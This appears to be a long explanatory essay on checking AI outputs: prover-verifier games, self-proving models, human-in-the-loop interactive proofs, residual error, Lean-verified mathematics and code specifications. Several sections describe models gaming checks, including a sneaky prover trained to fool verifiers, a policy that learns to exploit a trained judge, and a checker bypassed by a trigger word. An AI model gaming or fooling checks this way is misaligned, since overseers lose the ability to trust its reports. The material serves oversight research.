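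As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and far more of them were correct. This result comes from about 16,000 judgments by 75 people. Solutions that fooled the small verifier also seemed to fool people more often in later rounds, but the evidence is a pilot study with ten people and an admittedly flawed design.

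Training became unstable and produced poor solutions when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that an ideal outcome of the game, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy, gives both completeness and soundness. But the proof assumes that the prover can be any function, and nothing guarantees that training reaches this outcome. So, unlike a pass on Freivalds' test, the verifier's approval doesn't come with a known error probability. Training also requires problems with known answers, so it's unclear how well the method would work for tasks like legal advice.

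### The legibility tax

The *legibility tax* is the accuracy a model loses when it learns to make its answers easy to check. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only to be correct. They suspected the loss was so large because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its explanation. They suggested having a second model rewrite the working. Similarly, a model loses less accuracy to a required output format when it reasons first and formats its answer afterwards.

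In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a *solver* only to get the right answer and then left it unchanged. A *translator* learned to rewrite the solver's solutions for a small verifier, in one of two roles. The faithful translator had to keep the solver's final answer, while the sneaky translator saw the correct answer and had to argue for a different one. The verifier learned to separate correct solutions from incorrect ones, whichever role produced them.

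In the theoretical version of the game, the translator maximizes the average of

½ × r(v, f) + ½ × r(v′, w).

Here *v* and *v′* are the verifier's scores for the faithful and sneaky versions. *f* is 1 if the faithful version keeps the solver's answer and 0 otherwise, and *w* is 1 if the sneaky version's answer is wrong and 0 otherwise. The reward *r* is always higher for a version that fits its role than for one that doesn't, and among versions that fit, it rises with the verifier's score. Kim and Lee prove that an ideal outcome of this game gives soundness, completeness and a translator that always keeps the solver's answer.

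In practice, the translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of 1,024 test problems, so it lost almost no accuracy:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One prover doing both jobs | 22.3% |

The comparison with the single prover probably exaggerates the benefit. That prover had to write its explanation without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may be another main cause of its low accuracy. They also used a small model from 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how large the tax would be for current models.

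It's also unclear whether the translations are easier to check, because Kim and Lee didn't test them on people. In their one example, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator wrote that 42 books were borrowed yesterday and 3 × 42 = 126 today, then answered 168. The sneaky translator wrote the same two steps and answered 126. The correct version omits the addition, the only step that would have shown a reader which answer was right. The faithfulness test can't detect this omission because it compares only final answers.

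Another problem is that the faithful translator has to defend the solver's answer even when it is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems. Kim and Lee's training reward penalizes very convincing explanations of wrong answers, but it penalizes less convincing ones more. An explanation with a below-average score earns −2, while one with an above-average score earns minus that score, which can't be worse than about −1.7 in a batch of four. An overseer would want the translator to make a wrong answer look doubtful. It might help to let the translator report that it can't justify the solver's answer, like the "unreadable" option for a smudged invoice.

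### Proving each answer to a fixed verifier

A trained verifier may have weaknesses that nobody has found. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, avoid this risk by training only the prover. Their verifier is an algorithm that people write by hand and prove sound. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), which also trains verifiers, identifies this as a main difference between the two approaches.

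A *Self-Proving Model* gives an answer and then uses an interactive proof to convince the verifier that the answer is correct. A classic example shows how questions can replace a certificate. A color-blind person holds two balls that look identical to them, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The holder hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. The friend can always tell if the colors differ, but can only guess if the balls are identical, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. The test works only if the friend can't see the coin.

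Amit and colleagues require soundness in every case: for any question and any wrong answer, no prover can convince the verifier with a probability above some small number *s*, even with access to the verifier's code and unlimited computing power. Classical completeness requires an honest prover that can prove every correct answer, which is too much to expect of a trained model. They instead measure *verifiability*, the share of typical questions on which the model gives an answer and convinces the verifier. A model with verifiability β must be right on at least β − s of those questions. To decide whether to rely on a particular answer, the user runs the verifier on it.

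Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors, for which the proof is the two-number certificate described earlier (−1 and 3 for the numbers 84 and 30). The verifier asks no questions, so this is the simplest kind of interactive proof. A very small model, with 6.3 million parameters, learned to handle pairs of numbers up to 10,000:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved correct | False alarm rate |
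|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None | |
| Answers with valid proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% | 39% |
| Same, then practice with the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% | 21% |
| Answers with valid proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% | 3% |

The verifier rejects every wrong answer, however the model was trained. Better training reduces only the false alarm rate, because more correct answers then come with valid proofs. The legibility tax here is about one percentage point.

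When the model practices with the verifier, it writes an answer and a proof, and training reinforces them only if the verifier accepts. This requires no example proofs, but the model must already succeed some of the time. It also took four million training steps, compared with 100,000 for learning from examples. The intermediate steps in the last row come from Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find the certificate. The models also proved answers for pairs that need more steps than the examples showed, so they had learned more than how to copy those steps.

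Using an automatic verifier has since become a standard way to train large models. Amit and colleagues regard the common method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as an implementation of their own method. They also count models that write formal proofs as Self-Proving Models for a particular proof system.

The main limitation is that someone must write a sound verifier for each kind of task. In these experiments, each task also needs its own model, although Amit and colleagues suggest training one model to satisfy many verifiers.

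### One prover and a few human judgments

Interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. But the general method translates every step of a computation into algebra, so it fails when a step requires asking a person for a judgment or looking something up on the web. Theorists call such an outside source an *oracle*, because the proof can use its answers but not its inner workings.

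One way around this is debate, in which two AI models defend opposing answers before a judge. The theory assumes that the models are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. A dishonest model may also build an argument whose flaw is very hard to find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) tries to solve this problem by changing the form of the debate.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, ICML 2026) shows that one prover can sometimes be enough. One prover isn't always enough, because Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already proved that no such method works for every computation. If the result depends on every one of the oracle's answers, the verifier has to check them all.

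Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is *robust*, which means that changing a small share of the oracle's answers can't change the result. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 customer complaints and reports that most concern late deliveries. Deciding what a complaint is about takes human judgment. If the true share is only 40%, the agent must mislabel more than 1,000 complaints to reach its false conclusion. A simplified version of the protocol works like this:

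1. The agent commits to a label for every complaint, so that it can't change any later.
2. It proves that these labels lead to the reported conclusion. (Here a script could simply count them, but other computations may be too long to repeat.)
3. A person picks 50 complaints at random, labels them and compares the results.

The chance that all 50 miss the false labels is at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The person makes 50 judgments instead of 10,000. In general, the number of judgments depends mainly on the share of answers that can change without affecting the result, rather than on the total number. If that share is ε, the most efficient protocol needs roughly 1/ε judgments.

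The full protocols also handle computations in which later questions depend on earlier answers. One works backward through the layers of questions. The prover sends short checksums of all the answers at the start, which prevents it from changing them during the check. Some protocols are sound against provers with unlimited computing power, while others are more efficient but assume that the prover can't break certain kinds of cryptography.

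Chen and colleagues defend robustness on the grounds that human judgments contain errors, so a result that depends on a few judgments means little. They suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

This is reasonable for statistics about complaints but not for the opening example, a long legal contract that one bad clause can ruin. If five people judge each of 1,000 clauses, changing three of the 5,000 answers is enough to make a bad clause look good. Spot checks would need well over 1,000 judgments to have a good chance of finding one of those three, so it would be easier for one person to read every clause.

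Another protocol needs only one query and doesn't require robustness, but its oracle must be a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials disagree at almost every point, so checking one random point usually exposes a false one. A database can be converted into such a polynomial, but someone trustworthy then has to answer queries about the converted version. Nobody knows how to do this for human judgment.

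### When the person checking makes mistakes

In Chen and colleagues' protocols, human judgments define what is correct, and an algorithm that never errs does the rest of the checking. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) consider a human checker who sometimes makes mistakes.

In the protocol, the person repeatedly picks a check, the model supplies the details, and the person carries it out. The person accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if any check fails or time runs out first. Questions that only ask for clarification don't count as evidence.

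Three numbers describe each check:

- *q* is the highest probability that a false claim passes when the person makes no mistake.
- *c* is the lowest probability that the person carries out the check correctly.
- *a* is the lowest probability that an honest model gives an adequate response to a check of a true claim.

A false claim is certain to fail only if the person checks correctly and the check exposes the error, so its chance of passing is at most

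1 − c × (1 − q).

Multiplying this number over all the checks gives an upper limit on the chance of accepting a false claim, and doing the same with *a* × *c* gives a lower limit on the chance of accepting a true one. Both limits hold even if the person's mistakes are not independent, as long as *q*, *c* and *a* apply at every check, whatever happened earlier.

Suppose that a check exposes a false claim half of the time, like one trial of Freivalds' test, and that the model always responds adequately. Five checks then give these limits:

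| | False claim accepted | True claim accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Person never errs | At most 3.1% | 100% |
| Person is right at least 95% of the time | At most 4.0% | At least 77% |

Mistakes reduce soundness only slightly, because a false claim has to pass every check. They reduce completeness much more, because one mistake can be enough to reject a true claim. Adding checks makes it less likely that a false claim is accepted but more likely that a true one is rejected, so for some tasks no number of checks meets the overseer's targets for both.

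Splitting the work into smaller checks can help if each check is much easier to carry out. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a person who multiplies two matrices by hand gets the right result 93.8% of the time, so the person could accept a false product up to 6.2% of the time. With the same total effort, five trials of Freivalds' test reduce that maximum to 3.3% and still accept a true product at least 91.1% of the time. But Zhang and colleagues assumed these error rates rather than measured them. If direct multiplication were somewhat easier, it would also meet their target of 5%.

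Random checks are a poor choice when a false claim can appear in only one place. Suppose a conference schedule has to satisfy 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two sessions at once, and an organizer checks one at random each time. A schedule with a single conflict passes 99% of these checks. An organizer who never makes mistakes would still need 299 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting it below 5%, and one who is right 90% of the time would need 332. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks, and the less reliable organizer would miss the conflict at most 1% of the time. But they would probably also reject a good schedule by mistake, so they would need a tool that makes each check more reliable.

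Free-form questioning has no such guarantees. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers and decided whether to accept them. On difficult science questions, Haiku accepted unchanged 67% of Sonnet's correct initial answers and 15% of its wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no longer evidence that an answer was right.

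*c* is the hardest number to establish because it has to hold for every response the model might give, including accurate ones that make the check confusing. Zhang and colleagues, who tested no people, point out that a person's average success rate doesn't establish this. Presentation can greatly affect how well people check answers, as in the study where highlights made students worse at recognizing wrong ones. A model that controls how its evidence looks may therefore be able to make the person less reliable without saying anything false.

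## What the overseer still has to check

The *residual error* of a check is the share of accepted outputs that are still wrong. It depends on three numbers: the share *p* of outputs that are wrong before the check, the detection rate *d* and the false alarm rate *f*. The check accepts a share 1 − d of the wrong outputs and 1 − f of the correct ones, so the residual error is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

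Suppose the payment agent writes 1,000 reports and 100 of them are wrong. A script with a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 2% rejects 95 of the wrong reports and 18 of the correct ones. It accepts the other 5 wrong reports and 882 correct ones, so the residual error is 5/887, or about 0.6%. If the script detected only half of the wrong reports, it would accept 50 of them, and the residual error would be about 5.4%.

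| Wrong before the check | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Residual error | Rejected per 1,000 | Correct reports among the rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 2% | 0.6% | 113 | 18 |
| 10% | 50% | 2% | 5.4% | 68 | 18 |
| 10% | 95% | 20% | 0.7% | 275 | 180 |
| 1% | 95% | 2% | 0.05% | 29 | 20 |

False alarms hardly change the residual error. They cost time, because somebody has to look at each rejected report.

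The detection rate is the hardest of the three numbers to find, because nobody has a list of the errors that got through. The accounts manager could insert known errors and count how many the script catches, but the agent's own errors may be subtler, and the rate can fall if the agent learns to satisfy the script without doing the task. The manager could also reread a random sample of accepted reports in full. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted reports are wrong, the manager would have to read about 300 without finding an error, which would take 150 hours at half an hour each.

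### Better producers, more false alarms

With the better script and an agent that gets 10% of its reports wrong, the manager has 113 rejected reports to review. At half an hour each, this takes 56 hours, compared with 500 hours for reading all 1,000. References that lead straight to the evidence could shorten each review.

If the agent improves and gets only 1% wrong, the manager has 29 rejected reports to review, and about 20 of those are correct. The total work falls, but two thirds of it now goes to correct reports. A manager who keeps finding no errors may also start approving rejected reports without checking them carefully.

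In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) found this pattern when they had AI systems translate 227 mathematical statements from university textbooks into Lean. Lean can check whether a translation compiles, meaning it is well-formed code, but not whether it matches the textbook. So two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also graded each translation for faithfulness. A translation passed only if both judges gave it at least 9 out of 10.

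An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced 198 translations that compiled, but only 131 of them passed the judges. Three people then read all 67 rejected translations, and the majority found that 54 were wrong and 13 were fine. An expert also read 70 of the accepted translations and found 3 errors. By these figures, about 30% of the translations that compiled were wrong. The judges caught roughly 91% of those and rejected about 9% of the good ones. About 4% of the translations they accepted were wrong.

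The researchers then had GPT-5.2 grade translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the statements for each, compared with 21% when it translated them itself in one attempt. A final review found translation errors in only 4 of the 54 translations GPT-5.2 rejected. Someone who read all 54 would have spent more than 90% of the time on false alarms or on textbook statements that were ambiguous to begin with. Claude Opus 5.5 did part of the review, including of its own translations, so the true number of errors may be somewhat higher. But Zhang and colleagues had first compared the review with human judgments of other rejected translations, and it agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

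### Reading the specification once or every time

The overseer also has to read the specification, but this matters less the more often the same specification is used. Suppose the manager takes 20 hours to understand and approve the rules for payment reports. With the script in the first row of the table, each report then takes an average of 3.4 minutes to review instead of 30. The script saves time overall from the 46th report onward. After 1,000 reports, the manager has spent about 76 hours instead of 500.

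Each mathematical theorem has its own specification, which won't be reused for another theorem. If reading the formal statement takes as long as reading the original proof, the machine check saves no time, although it may still be more reliable. Software usually involves a mix of reusable and single-use specifications. "This program never crashes" applies to thousands of programs, but a correction to one program needs its own specification.

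### Tests and proofs for 500 software problems

Most overseers of AI-written code rely on tests. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured how many wrong fixes pass those tests. They started from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems that people reported in Python projects, each with the programmers' fix and tests that the AI doesn't see.

For every problem, AI agents wrote a formal specification and a version of the official fix in a language that a verifier can handle. In one example, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram because it computed the plot's edges from too few points. The specification requires every point to lie inside the edges and each of the four edges to touch a point. Without the second requirement, a program could pass by drawing an enormous plot.

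The correction calls other functions in the project, and proving them all correct would take too much work. The agents therefore described each one in an *axiom*, a statement assumed without proof, and tested the axioms by running the real functions on many inputs.

Before it entered the collection, each specification had to survive several attacks:

- The official correction had to satisfy it, and the original faulty code had to fail.
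- Software made small changes to the correction, such as replacing one operator, and most of the altered versions had to fail.
- AI auditors tried to write a wrong program that satisfied the specification, and looked for correct behavior that violated it.
- Software compared a runnable version of the verified code with the real Python code on at least 100,000 inputs.

The last test is necessary because the proof is about a translation of the code, not the Python that people run. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison for Rust programs. Such a comparison can expose differences but can't prove that there are none.

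Claude Opus 4.8's corrections passed the hidden tests on 425 of the 500 problems. An AI auditor then searched for new tests that the official correction passes and Claude's fails, and found one for 134 of the 425. Ma and colleagues describe this as about a quarter, which is the share of all 500 problems. But an overseer who relied on the hidden tests would accept all 425 corrections, so the residual error is 134 out of 425, or 31.5%. This figure could be too high, since an official correction may do things that nobody asked for, or too low, since the auditor may have missed some errors.

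The researchers also varied what Claude had to work with. The figures for formal specifications are averages over three verification systems:

| What Claude received | Problems that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The problem report | 85.0% |
| The report, with instructions to write and verify its own specification | 84.8% |
| The report and the places in the code to change | 88.2% |
| The report and a correct formal specification | 95.1% |

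A correct specification clearly helped, and only about a third of the gain came from revealing where to make the change. But a specification in structured English did even better on the tests, at 97.8%, so the benefit there seems to come from the information in the specification rather than its formality.

The formal version did better under the stricter scoring. When Claude's code also had to have a valid proof and match its correction, the average fell only to 94.2%. With the English specification, 80.0% of the corrections survived the auditor's search for differences. But these tests aren't equivalent, because a proof covers only what the specification mentions, while the auditor could use any difference from the official correction. So the study can't show exactly how much of the gap formal proof closes.

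### Why a model's own specification added nothing

When Claude wrote its own specification, it could usually prove that its code met that specification. The proof didn't help because Claude based both on the same reading of the problem. If Claude misunderstood what the user wanted, the code and the specification were wrong in the same way.

AI auditors examined specifications that Claude had written from the problem report alone. Only 56% passed. The most common defect, in 42.5% of them, was leaving out part of the required behavior. For example, if a correction involves three functions and the specification covers only two, a proof can be valid even when the third function is broken. Specifications much less often accepted faulty code in the functions they did cover.

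The audit could still be useful as a warning. In the runs where Claude wrote both a specification and a correction, 92% of the specifications failed the audit when the correction failed the hidden tests, and about 51% did when the correction passed them. If an overseer accepted only corrections whose specifications passed the audit, then by the formula about 2.7% of the accepted corrections would fail the tests, down from 15%. But the overseer would also have to reject or reread 57% of the corrections, and most of those had passed the tests.

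These results come from one model, which is older than Claude Opus 5.5. Newer models may write much better specifications, as they did when translating textbook statements, but nobody has repeated this experiment with them.

Some changes can't have such a specification. The researchers applied their method to a second collection of 266 larger Python problems, and it failed on 24. In 22 of those, the change made no difference that the verifiers could describe, usually because it only renamed or moved code.

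Testing is still worthwhile after a proof. The fuzz test that exposed the overflow in Lean's supporting software took about 19 hours, according to kirancodes.me's *Who Watches the Watchers*. In that time, Claude ran 16 testing programs that tried more than 105 million inputs, four of which caused crashes.

### Four questions about a Lean proof

The same division between what machines can check and what people must read runs through AI-written mathematics. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, writes Xena, a blog about Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives four questions to answer before relying on such a proof:

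1. Does the formal statement have the same meaning as the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Does it pass only because of a bug in Lean's kernel?

Only the first check needs a mathematician. In one of Buzzard's examples, two lines of Lean seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles, because Lean checks only that the statement is meaningful. Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover this mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds.

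In OpenAI's mathematics release, 290 of the results came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard suspects that it published some formalizations before they were finished. Still, a reader who knows only that the paper comes with a Lean proof would wrongly assume that the code proves the conjecture.

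The length of a statement depends on how many of its concepts Lean's users have already defined. Most of those definitions are in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts review. According to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, it has over 100,000 definitions and more than 700 contributors. Anything that Mathlib lacks is additional reading:

| Theorem or conjecture | Lines to read beyond Mathlib |
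|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 1 |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | More than 10,000 |

The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of it, and the theorem's statement draws on more than 900 files of AI-written Lean code. Only about 5,600 lines contain definitions that affect the statement's meaning, but reading them at a minute per line would take more than two working weeks. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the most unusual groups on the list.

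He says that the strongest evidence for the statement so far is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. The proof does rule out some mistakes. The theorem states that every finite simple group is on the list, so if a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But if a definition were so loose that it let in extra groups, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove, so the proof would not be evidence that the definition was right.

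### A one-line theorem and a 96-core computer

For Fermat's Last Theorem, the second question was the difficult one. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude wrote the first complete formal proof, which has over 13 million lines, in 11 days. Hales reports that an earlier formal proof, of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, took people about 20 years of work and ran to 500,000 lines.

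Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile the proof on his own computer. He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for it until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that compiling took nearly 20 times as long as compiling all of Mathlib. Few overseers could repeat this. The rest have to trust that whoever did so ran the software honestly, but they don't have to trust that person's understanding of the mathematics. Buzzard also ran the code in an isolated environment, because compiling AI-written Lean code can in principle delete files or do other harm.

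Reading the statement, by contrast, took almost no work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* explains that people wrote the one-line goal and no other Lean code. Claude's agents wrote the statements of the 29,511 theorems in the proof, and nobody has to read those to know that the final theorem is true.

The third question matters because code can compile without containing a full proof. Lean accepts `sorry` as a placeholder for a missing step, and an author can add any assumption as a new axiom. A program called comparator checks that the proof contains no `sorry` or added axioms and that it proves the statement the overseer supplied. For Fermat's Last Theorem, comparator confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and that the statement matches the one in Mathlib.

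The fourth question is about the trusted base. *The Lean Language Reference* (2026) describes a bug in Lean's kernel, fixed in July 2026, that would have let someone prove any statement, including a false one. Comparator did not protect against it. An independent checker, nanoda, didn't have this bug but had another, and the researcher who found the Lean bug showed that one proof could exploit both. A proof written in good faith is very unlikely to trigger two such bugs at once, so running a second checker protects well against accidents but less well against attacks.

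The machine questions now take little effort for small projects. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied all four questions to the 26 Lean files behind a website that AI models write. The latest version of Lean can run a proof through six kernels with one command, and all six accepted every file after some repairs. The repairs were needed because two files no longer compiled with the latest version, and eight theorems had come to depend on an axiom that the site said they didn't use. These problems appeared even though nobody had changed the files, so a passed check can go out of date when the checker changes.

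Checking the first question exposed more problems. AI agents compared each claim on the site with the matching Lean statement, and 13 claims went further than the files prove. No kernel could have found these mistakes, because they were in the English text around valid proofs.

For many of OpenAI's results, nobody has yet answered all four questions. Buzzard sees no reason to expect failures, and the only three papers withdrawn by mid-November had no Lean code. The essay *Can You Hear the Shape of a Lean Soundness Bug* is less confident and announces a bet on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof will pass comparator and then survive at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean users.

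### Does a checked theorem vouch for the paper?

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that a Lean proof may give no reason to trust the written proof it supposedly translates. An AI system usually revises its translation until Lean accepts it. If the written proof has an error, the system must replace the faulty step, and Lean doesn't compare the result with the original.

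They gave ChatGPT a simple theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and a deliberately wrong proof. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative for *x* = 0. When they asked for a Lean version of this argument, ChatGPT returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean proof was correct, but the written proof was still wrong.

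Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest version in Lean needs five and so is weaker. Another estimate has a different formula and derivation in Lean. They point out that Lean hasn't checked the paper's versions, but they don't claim that those versions are wrong.

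This is convincing for the written proof, which matters to anyone who wants to learn from the paper or use one of its intermediate results. For example, a mathematician who cites the estimate with four derivatives is relying on an argument that only people can check.

A mismatch between a proof and its written explanation matters much less to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. Lean accepted the final theorem with the weaker estimate, so the theorem doesn't need the stronger one. Bastounis and colleagues themselves accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. Likewise, the accounts manager doesn't care whether the proof about the scheduling program follows the agent's explanation, as long as the program never pays an invoice twice.

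### Statements that change in translation

The argument is more serious when it applies to the statement itself. For example, a textbook defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution, then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and notes that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If the equation has a solution for every natural number, *n* doesn't exist and the sentence is meaningless. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so *r* equals 1 in the translation and Lean accepts the proof.

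Bastounis and colleagues show that no program can determine in every such case whether *n* exists, even with a solution to the halting problem, the unsolvable problem of determining whether any given program will finish. They conclude that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem.

That conclusion applies only to a translator that must handle every possible text, so people may still be able to check a particular statement. The halting problem has no general solution, yet every packet filter that Necula and Lee's host accepted was guaranteed to finish. A translator could also decline the cases it can't settle. Few overseers will meet a definition as awkward as the one in the example, but they should all know that Lean fills some gaps with default values.

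A Meta project provides better practical evidence of the danger. In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Hales lists the project among the year's milestones, but Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results and disagreed. One looked at a book for which Meta reported 56% of the target statements as translated, and found a fatal error in every one. Other AI systems had done most of the checking for whether the translations were faithful. Experts found the problems quickly once they read the statements, which supports the view that people should read them.

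If a theorem in a library has a misleading name, later proofs that use it are still valid, because the theorem is true as written. A wrong definition does more damage. Every later statement that uses it means something different from what readers expect, and all the proofs can still pass.

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman says that he believes theorems checked in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He thinks a mathematician has to try to refute a result and fail in order to know that it is true. That is a good reason to keep studying proofs, but it doesn't give an overseer with 1,000 payment reports a reason to distrust a checker, because the overseer needs a reliable answer, not a deeper understanding of invoices.

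### Checking a specification for loopholes

*AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) includes instructions to an AI translator that also work as a reading list for overseers. They forbid the translator to:

- drop or weaken a condition, or add a new one;
- choose definitions that leave the theorem with no cases to cover;
- prove a weaker result in place of the real one;
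- build the conclusion into a definition.

If the translator can't prove the honest statement, it should leave the proof unfinished and report this.

A loophole can be hard to spot even in a short specification. Suppose the manager asks for a guarantee that the balance never becomes negative, and the agent writes this in Lean as `0 ≤ balance - amount`, with both numbers of type `Nat`. That type has no negative numbers, so Lean computes 100 − 150 as 0. The condition is therefore true for every balance and amount, and a program that pays out ten times the balance would satisfy it. The earlier example avoids this problem by requiring the payment to be at most the balance.

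The manager can catch this error without knowing this detail of Lean. SWE-Proof required the original faulty code to fail each specification, and the same test works here. The manager can ask for a scheduling program that obviously overspends, such as one that pays $150 from a balance of $100, and have Lean test that example against the specification. If the example passes, the specification is wrong, whatever the agent has proved about its own program.

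## How models can satisfy a check without doing the task

A loophole in a specification does little harm if the payment agent only makes random mistakes, because few of them will happen to pass the check through the loophole. The danger is greater if developers train or instruct the agent to pass the check. Any attempt that exploits the loophole then counts as a success, and training makes similar attempts more likely.

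### Random faults and strategic producers

Error-detecting codes are designed for random faults. A program computes a checksum from the whole message, and if noise on a cable then flips some bits, the message will match its checksum only by chance. With a good 32-bit checksum, this happens in about one of every four billion random corruptions. But anyone who can rewrite the message can run the same program and attach the right checksum to the new version. The check then misses every change, however long the checksum is.

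Cryptographers solve this problem by including a secret key in the calculation so that an attacker can't compute the matching value. The random vector in Freivalds' test plays a similar role.

A language model that writes both an answer and its redundant parts can make them agree, just as someone who alters a message can recompute its checksum to match. This doesn't require an intent to deceive, because training reinforces any output that passes the check, including outputs that lack the property the designers wanted to test. Producing such an output is called *gaming the check*.

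### How training lowers the detection rate

The script from the earlier example rejects 95 of the 100 wrong reports in a batch of 1,000. Suppose the other five have wrong bank accounts, which the script doesn't check, and the developers then train the agent to write reports that the script accepts. Ignoring false alarms, the result could be either of these:

| | Before training | Fewer detectable errors | Fewer detectable errors, more wrong accounts |
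|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reports rejected | 95 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong reports accepted | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Detection rate | 95% | 67% | 17% |
| Residual error | 0.6% | 0.5% | 5.1% |

The detection rate falls in both cases. This is harmless if the agent has only stopped making the errors that the script can detect. But if it has also stopped looking up bank accounts, because doing so earns no reward, one accepted report in twenty is wrong. The accounts manager sees ten rejected reports either way and may conclude that the agent has improved.

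Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, observed a similar effect when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems. A hand-written program compared the model's answers with the answer key, and a small AI judge reviewed those the program rejected. The researchers then trained the judge to be more accurate. The new judge recognized 62% of the correct answers in a fixed set that the program had rejected, up from 49%. Of the answers it accepted, 73% were correct, up from 68%.

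When trained with the better judge, Qwen learned to write answers that the judge wrongly accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 55.6%, compared with 57.3% with the original judge. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that the better judge's scores diverged from a stronger model's only after about 450 training steps. An overseer who measured the judge's accuracy before then would have had no warning.

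Random mistakes by a checker usually do less damage. If the detection rate is *d* and the false alarm rate is *f*, a correct answer earns the reward with probability 1 − f and a wrong one with probability 1 − d. Being correct raises the chance of a reward by

(1 − f) − (1 − d) = d − f.

As long as d − f is positive, training should favor correct answers, though more slowly than with a perfect checker. In a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the verdicts on 40% of questions. This left d − f at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, but Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a math test, compared with 75.9% when the verdicts were correct. Llama 3.1 8B was less robust and collapsed when 30% of the verdicts were wrong.

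The formula assumes that a wrong answer's chance of passing doesn't depend on what it contains. Egashira and colleagues, whose experiments Gupta and Joshi summarize, broke this assumption. Their checker for arithmetic problems also accepted any answer containing a certain word. A model trained with this checker reached 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% when trained with an accurate checker. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

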